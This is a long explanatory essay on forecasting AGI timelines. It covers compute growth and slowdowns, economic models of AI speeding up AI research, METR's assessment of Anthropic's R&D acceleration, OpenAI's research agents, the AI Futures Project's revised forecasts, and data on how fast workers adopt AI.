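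Multiplying Epoch AI's two rates (5 × 2.8) gives about 14-fold growth in effective compute a year. That is 1.15 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.4 under Cotra's assumptions. If an estimate of the compute AGI requires is wrong by three orders of magnitude, the forecast is therefore wrong by 2.6 years at today's rate and 7.5 years at Cotra's.

The same arithmetic can turn the anchors into dates. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. After five years of algorithmic progress at 2.8-fold a year, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would take about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, which is already above the lifetime anchor's median.

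| Anchor | Reached at 14-fold growth a year | Reached at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2033 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 | 2039 |
| Long horizon | 2032 | 2045 |
| Evolution | 2036 | 2055 |

These dates show when the largest training run would match each median if growth continued at the same rate, not when AGI would arrive. They also assume that the algorithmic gains measured on language models would help a transformative model equally. But they show why the disagreement over anchors matters less than it did in 2020. At the faster growth rate, moving from the short-horizon anchor to the evolution anchor, which requires a billion times as much compute, delays the date by eight years. For the medium-horizon anchor, the choice of growth rate alone shifts the date by nine years.

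### What a slowdown would do

The faster column depends on compute continuing to grow 5-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to METR's time horizon if it doesn't. Their model has two parts:

- The time horizon depends on effective compute. At a fixed level of algorithms, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.
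- Algorithmic progress depends on the compute that companies spend on experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.

A slowdown in compute growth therefore slows the growth of the horizon both by making training runs smaller and by slowing algorithmic progress. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of 5-fold growth is about 2.2-fold, and a horizon that doubled every four months would double every eight.

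To test the first part, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same, so differences in the horizon should come from compute. They plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. This rose to 95% when they adjusted for the inefficient balance of size and data in some models. However, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The test also can't support the second part of the model, because it holds algorithms fixed.

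The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Under these projections, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

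These delays assume the old seven-month doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, the earlier extrapolation reached a one-month horizon in May 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. The model also has trouble explaining the recent speed-up. Going from seven months to four should have required total research compute to grow much faster, roughly 17-fold a year if it had been growing 5-fold. Epoch AI's figures for training compute show no such increase. Something other than compute growth, probably the arrival of reasoning models, lengthened the horizon, and other factors could do so again during a slowdown.

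The assumption most open to dispute is that compute is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only until such a process begins. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year and doesn't account for millions of AI researchers joining them.

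### Money, chips and power

Companies can't raise compute 5-fold a year indefinitely, because the world's supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. The leading companies have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the total. Suppose they use a fifth of the world's AI compute, and their use grows 5-fold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Their share would double every year and reach 100% in a little over two years.

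Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most AI compute is still outside the top companies, though the exact share is uncertain. These companies' compute should therefore keep growing rapidly through 2026. Within a few years, they may hold so much of the total that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Avoiding a slowdown would then require faster chip production. Epoch AI thinks this would take dramatic economic changes, since AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

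Some suppliers are growing much faster than average. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Unit sales rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. But one supplier's best quarter is weak evidence about the world total, which had still been growing at the 2.5-fold rate.

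The evidence on power is older, from *Takeoff speeds update*, which estimated in 2025 that a leading training run in 2027 would need between several hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts, and called this feasible. It predicted serious constraints on runs 10 to 100 times larger, which the trend would reach in about 2030. By then each leading company would also have to spend close to $1 trillion to train and serve its next generation of models, which the update called unlikely unless AGI already looked very close. Limits on money and chips therefore suggest a slowdown in the same few years, and limits on power may add to it.

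If growth in training compute fell to 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of chip sales, a thousandfold error in the estimated compute requirement would shift the forecast arrival date by 3.5 years instead of 2.6. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, the shift would be 4.6 years. A forecast based on compute should therefore put more probability on the years before the slowdown than on the same number of years after it, and have a long tail. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time growth slows, the remaining wait could be much longer than it would be at today's growth rates, unless AI researchers can make up for the slower growth in compute.

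## When AI speeds up AI research and the rate changes

AI could make up for slower growth in compute by doing more of the research. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then does more of the work of finding better algorithms. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating, and a forecaster who extends today's rate will give a date that is too late. If it is weak, the boost from AI fades as good ideas become harder to find.

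### Davidson's model

In Cotra's biological anchors model, algorithms and hardware improve at fixed rates, so the model leaves out the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy made two large changes to that model. First, progress in algorithms and hardware depends on how much companies spend on research, and that spending rises as AI becomes more valuable. Second, AI starts to do some of the research long before it can do all of it.

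Davidson measures the last stage of progress from "20%-AI" to "100%-AI". A 20%-AI could readily do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and a 100%-AI could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that a firm could automate the task profitably with less than a year of work. His best guess was that a 100%-AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as a 20%-AI. At the 14-fold annual growth calculated earlier from Epoch AI's estimates, that increase would take 3.5 years. Davidson expected growth during this period to exceed 5-fold a year and thought it could reach 100-fold, at which rate the increase would take two years.

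He gave about a 15% chance that the crossing would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than five. According to Astral Codex Ten, his central prediction was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. These are forecasts of what AI could do, not of how many firms would be using it.

In Davidson's model, a slower crossing makes AGI arrive earlier if the difficulty of AGI stays fixed. A slow crossing means that 20%-AI is much easier to build than AGI, so it appears sooner and has longer to speed up research. Shortening the crossing by two years delayed 100%-AI by three years. Early signs of AI helping with research can therefore appear long before AGI, although that help still makes AGI arrive sooner.

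The size of the gap is the weakest part of the model. Davidson worried that AI might use strengths such as memory and vast amounts of practice to automate many tasks early, then take far longer to automate the rest. Like Cotra's model, his also needs a figure for the effective compute required to reach AGI, which nobody can measure.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

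improvement in algorithms per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of today's algorithms and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra labour helps, and *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, L^λ ÷ A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same and *β* is above zero, growth slows as algorithms improve. Economists have found this pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

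Now suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the research labour that AI can supply. *L* then rises in step with *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). With *λ* = 1, there are two possible outcomes:

- If *β* is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates.
- If *β* is 1.25, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and progress fades even though AI does all the work.

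The ratio λ ÷ β is the return to research. In this simple case, progress accelerates by itself if the return is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each "response" is the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The condition contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Full automation isn't enough to cause an explosion if ideas get harder to find too quickly.

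The return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided both are steady. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency in the initial stage of training triples each year, and two estimates for the whole training process, in which efficiency grows 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort has tripled each year, the three estimates imply returns of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1, so the evidence doesn't settle even the first term of the condition, the return to research.

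Cunningham and colleagues also tried a calibration based on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helped them. In September 2026 they concluded that the feedback loop was probably too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

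*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI research with how quickly that research gets harder. It finds that progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, and can become self-sustaining before anyone sees a speed-up. A forecaster who observes research running at twice its old speed therefore still has to work out whether the speed will keep rising.

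A real acceleration could also stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts". For example, if the code that runs calculations on chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Progress might also accelerate only in narrow abilities such as optimising algorithms. AI could then become extremely good at AI research while improving much more slowly at the other work that most AGI definitions include.

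### Do experiments need too much compute?

The main objection to a rapid feedback loop is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company could run a million AI researchers and still leave most of them waiting for computing time to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that never reached a product.

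How serious this is depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. Suppose a company gets 100 times as much research labour but no more chips. If every experiment needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, and the chips are already busy, the extra labour adds nothing. If labour and compute contribute equally and can partly replace each other, research effort rises with the square root of labour, so it grows tenfold. In that case, the return to research must exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to sustain itself, and only the highest of the three returns calculated above does.

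The usual reply is that an AI that is good at choosing what to test, interpreting results and noticing bugs early would learn more from the same chips. More capable AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, but this loop is slower because chips take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far labour can replace compute was inconclusive, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

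Some indirect evidence counts against strict bottlenecks in human work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. If half of their work had been something other than coding, and that half strictly limited the rest, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of useful code. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone probably make individual researchers more than twice as productive, though he notes that some colleagues disagree. A less impressive explanation, raised in the discussion of his argument, is that when code is easy to produce, a team tests many more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. The figure also concerns people's time, so it doesn't measure whether a shortage of chips limits experiments.

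### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its forecasting model around this dispute. In the model, effective compute determines how good AI is at coding and at "research taste", which is judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Human and AI coding labour, together with compute, determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much each one improves its algorithms. Those improvements raise effective compute, which makes AI better at both coding and research taste.

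The group's two milestones correspond to these abilities. The Automated Coder, defined earlier, covers only coding, so a company that has one may still need people to decide what to test. A company reaches the later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This requires excellent research taste as well as coding. After coding is automated, compute still limits the number of experiments, so further acceleration depends heavily on taste.

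To produce dates, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The first version inferred this from METR's time horizon, which raises the problems with thresholds and growth curves discussed earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group prefers the uplift method because its members have a clearer idea of how large the speed-up from an Automated Coder would be.

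The method extrapolates uplift minus 1. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the amount above 1 is AI's contribution. If that amount doubles at a steady rate:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

At a hypothetical company, AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, and the excess of this multiplier over 1 doubles every six months. To reach a target multiplier of 10, the excess must grow from 0.5 to 9. That 18-fold increase takes 4.17 doublings, or about 25 months.

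| Months from now | Uplift minus 1 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 18 | 4 | 5 |
| 24 | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 9 | 10 |

Engineers at this company would go from 1.5 to 3 times their old speed in the first year and from 3 to 9 times in the second, even though the doubling time stayed the same. Someone who extrapolated uplift without first subtracting 1 would expect the company to reach the target in only 16 months.

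Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. With these inputs, the simple formula gives 21 months, or May 2028. His overall median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, six months earlier. The full forecast also uses the other two methods, and the group expects uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially.

The present uplift is surprisingly hard to measure, and it matters a lot. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, the figures he considered give these dates:

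| Present coding uplift | Source | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study of developers | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR's study probably gives too low a figure. In an update that February, METR (2026) explained that developers were less likely to take part, or to submit a task, if they expected AI to help a lot. The study therefore missed some of the people and tasks with the largest gains. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. The result was six months old when Kokotajlo used it, which is another reason to treat it as a lower bound.

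Anthropic's survey probably errs in the other direction. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's case in May, it found that such a survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. A speed-up can also exceed the increase in the work's value, and a separate METR (2026) survey distinguished the two. For example, people who use AI to make extra charts they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with are working much faster but not adding nearly as much value.

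Biased surveys can still help estimate how fast uplift is growing. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. Uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, or about 3.6 doublings, which implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower. If staff exaggerated equally both times, the growth estimate would be fairly sound, but nobody has checked whether they did.

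### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders published the first direct estimate of the speed-up in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

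Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week assessment by a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Their main public measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

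Unreleased models affect this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that public models alone fit a single jump when Claude Mythos was released, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models don't fit that pattern. This is a good reason to give METR's assessment more weight than outside benchmark trends, which can only include released models.

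The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI linked to the speed-up it found in April, can't easily explain a further acceleration after METR's baseline period, because they had already appeared during it.

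To double the overall rate of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as productive. Suppose half of past progress came from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast for total progress to run 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the part of the speedup that METR's guess attributes to AI. If research effort rises only with the square root of labour, as in the earlier example, AI must have multiplied research labour almost sixfold. In August, Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at only a factor of 2. Either AI was helping researchers much more than he thought, compute was limiting them less than the square root implies, or METR's guess is too high.

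Readers can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't verify this finding, which bears directly on the compute objection.

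METR had reason to be careful. It took no payment from Anthropic, but the company gave it free use of AI, and METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer there. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of that report, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

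The strongest evidence for a lower figure is that the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all companies. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the higher estimate would still hold. METR also warned that the benchmarks were becoming saturated and that their connection to broader abilities was uncertain.

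### OpenAI's research agents

Two weeks later, OpenAI published evidence about individual research tasks instead of the overall pace. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports a 75% failure rate on code for running models.

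An agent's success rate doesn't measure how much it speeds up research, because people still have to give it instructions and check its results. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds, the researcher saves two and a half hours. If it fails, the researcher has to do the whole task alone and loses half an hour.

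| Agent's success rate | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

A researcher who had divided the day equally between checking training runs and difficult coding would become about 1.5 times as fast overall. The difficult coding, which agents do badly, would then take up 71% of the researcher's time. Further gains at checking training runs would hardly help, but a modest improvement at the difficult coding would help a lot.

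OpenAI had described the same problem in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title. It warned that the least automatable tasks would become the important bottlenecks, and that compute might matter more as other limits eased. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday. That would have quadrupled the research organisation's labour if each agent workday were worth a human one, but OpenAI did not claim that it was. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

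These figures are better evidence about the Automated Coder than about the Superhuman AI Researcher. Agents wrote code, ran experiments and fixed technical problems, while high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output. That small share doesn't prove that agents are bad at planning, which may need very few words. But people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. METR likewise judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

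OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would still work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its target without building what the AI Futures Project calls a Superhuman AI Researcher.

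### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved in 2026

The group revised its forecasts three times between April and November, each time towards earlier dates. The first two revisions concern the Automated Coder.

| Forecast date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
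| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue |

In April, the AI Futures Project adopted METR's newer test and added results from newly evaluated models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

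The shorter doubling time probably moved the forecast more than the lower requirement did. If Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours, one-fifth of its 50% horizon, it was nearly ten doublings short of a working year. Saving 1.5 months on each doubling brings the date forward by about 15 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months at the faster rate. The total of about 21 months is more than the actual shift of about a year and a half, probably because Kokotajlo already expected later doublings to get shorter.

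The August revision was smaller and improved the method more than it changed the dates. Adding uplift and revenue made the group rely less on time horizons. The authors still disagreed widely, with Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder running from January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. An earlier, simpler model by Kwa, which METR's *Notes* lists under February 2026, used the same basic approach with only eight parameters and predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

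Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The forecasts changed more between August and November than the dates "November 2027" and "2027" suggest, because the first is for the Automated Coder and the second is for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a much harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his forecast for it moved by about a year. Lifland's moved by at least two years, since he had not expected even the Automated Coder until January 2030.

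METR's report was the largest single reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about what 80% of a doubling comes to on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. After such a surprise, the group tried several simpler methods alongside its own model:

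| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

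The last method simulates thousands of futures with different inputs and discards those that contradict the new estimate. Its median date was only three months after the article appeared. The median moved later when the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the remaining runs were accelerating less sharply.

This method deserves less trust than its precise date suggests. Very few runs survive, and they tend to have unusual inputs. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, but METR and OpenAI reported little sign of this. The model may also have failed because of its structure, which selecting its most extreme runs would not fix. Lifland and colleagues examined possible causes of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

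The simple extrapolations don't have that problem, and most of them still point to 2027. However, they draw heavily on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measurements were independent. The case for 2027 also depends heavily on which value in METR's range is correct. If Anthropic's overall speed-up were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz. Using METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, with the same share due to AI, gives about 1.3. Forecasters who started from either result would have much less reason to move their date for the Superhuman AI Researcher into 2027.

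## From capability to use: how fast AI is deployed

A forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 concerns what one company might have running on its own computers. It doesn't cover when hospitals, shops and insurers would use anything comparable. Use grows at its own rate, which people can measure and extrapolate much as they do a time horizon, if they specify the kind of use.

### Availability, adoption, depth and effect

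An AI system is *available* once people can get it. *Adoption* is the share of people or firms that use it at all, and *depth of use* is how much of their work they use it for. The *economic effect* is the resulting change in output, profits or employment. Use can lag far behind availability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

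The most detailed American figures come from a quarterly survey that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run. The table combines results from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by a regional branch of the US central bank, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure, United States, spring 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% |
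| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people use it | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saves, by users' own estimates | 2.2% |

Any of these could answer the question "how much do Americans use AI?", and the first is 28 times the last.

Nearly 14,000 workers in the survey also marked which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they do and which they regularly use AI for. For more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who do the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks. The St. Louis Fed describes this as widespread but shallow adoption.

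AI's capabilities explain only part of the difference in use between occupations. Researchers have scored occupations by how well AI suits their tasks, and some of these scores account for roughly half of the variation in use. Based on the scores, 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use AI, but only 16.8% do, probably because they handle sensitive records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about double the predicted rate. Even within one occupation, some people use AI for many tasks and others for none, and experience with AI seems to matter more than age or education. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their work than newer users do, so the share of work done with AI should keep growing even if AI stops improving.

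### The adoption curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the *odds* of use grow exponentially. The odds are the share that uses the technology divided by the share that doesn't, so a share of 20% means odds of 0.25. The formula for time horizons then gives the time to reach a target, with the odds in place of task length.

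Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, uses a starting point of 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. The odds at that point are 0.057 ÷ 0.943, or about 0.06. At 50% the odds are 1, which is 16.5 times as high, or about four doublings away.

| Doublings of the odds | Share of tasks | If the odds double every year | If they double every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 2025 | 2025 |
| 1 | 11% | 2026 | 2028 |
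| 2 | 19% | 2027 | 2031 |
| 3 | 33% | 2028 | 2034 |
| 4 | 49% | 2029 | 2037 |
| 6 | 79% | 2031 | 2043 |
| 8 | 94% | 2033 | 2049 |

AI would therefore reach half of all tasks in about 4 years at the faster rate and 12 at the slower one. The first doubling adds five percentage points to the share of tasks and the fourth adds about 17, so someone who watches only the share can mistake a steady process for a sudden take-off.

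This calculation assumes a ceiling of 100%, which nothing in the data supports. With a lower ceiling, the odds become the share divided by the gap between the share and the ceiling. If AI can only assist with 60% of tasks, reaching half takes 5.6 doublings instead of four, or 17 years at the slower rate. With a ceiling of 45%, the share never reaches half. We can't tell the ceiling from early data, because after one doubling the share would be 10.8% with a ceiling of 100% and 10.4% with a ceiling of 60%. Surveyed workers reported no AI use for some tasks, such as driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients, so a ceiling well below 100% is plausible until robots improve.

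### Where the 5.7% comes from

The 5.7% figure measures work hours, not tasks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares it with forecasts that he and others made for the LEAP panel. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces the panel's question, which is about the percentage of work hours in the St. Louis Fed survey. The figure's date is also doubtful, since AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, links it to August 2025.

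Bick, Blandin and Deming calculate such figures from survey answers, according to their data notes, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. People who used AI for work in the past week report whether they used it on one workday, several or all, and whether they actively used it on those days for under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more. These answers give a lower and an upper bound, and the published figure is the midpoint. For example, someone who works five eight-hour days and reports using AI for one to four hours on every one of them used it for between 5 and 20 hours of a 40-hour week. The estimate for that person is 31% of work hours, even if the true share is nearer 15%.

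The growth rate is also uncertain. The share of work hours involving AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, so the odds that a work hour involved AI doubled about every 2.3 years. At that rate, half of all work hours would involve AI in about 2035. If growth is measured from August 2025, when the share was 5.7%, the doubling time is almost five years and the date moves to around 2045. The median LEAP expert's forecasts of 4% for 2025 and 18% for 2030 imply a doubling every 2.1 years, close to the faster estimate.

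A more basic problem is that the statistic counts hours people spend working with AI, so a job disappears from it once an agent takes over completely. This problem will grow as AI improves, and a measure suited to AI that helps people could level off or fall just as AI begins to replace them.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor published the best-known case for slow deployment in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Their conclusion, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes it, is that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". They aren't predicting that AI will stop improving or that it will matter little, and they compare it to electricity. The argument runs roughly as follows:

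1. AI has its benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a company develops it.
2. Development and deployment take four steps. Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limit.
3. Many of the limits on the later steps lie outside the technology, so more capable AI doesn't remove them.
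4. This remains true even if AI improves itself.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the survey data fit the second, since most American workers who use AI still use it for a small part of their work. The argument depends mostly on the third. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or some other constraint still slows the rest. In law, faster work by one side may lead the other side to produce more work too.

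On the fourth premise, they also judged in 2025 that AI research was nowhere close to self-improvement. METR's assessment of Anthropic counts against that judgement. It doesn't count against the premise, because an AI that improves its own algorithms still can't change medical licensing. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

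Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hard to test. They say 2027 will be much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They also hold that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. That is consistent, because their claim is about use, but it means only data on use can show whether they are right.

### The electric factory

The view that AI will take decades to deploy gets much of its appeal from a comparison with electricity. The economic historian Paul David made the comparison in a 1990 paper about why computers had not yet raised productivity. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a guide to the paper, quotes the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". David showed that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity.

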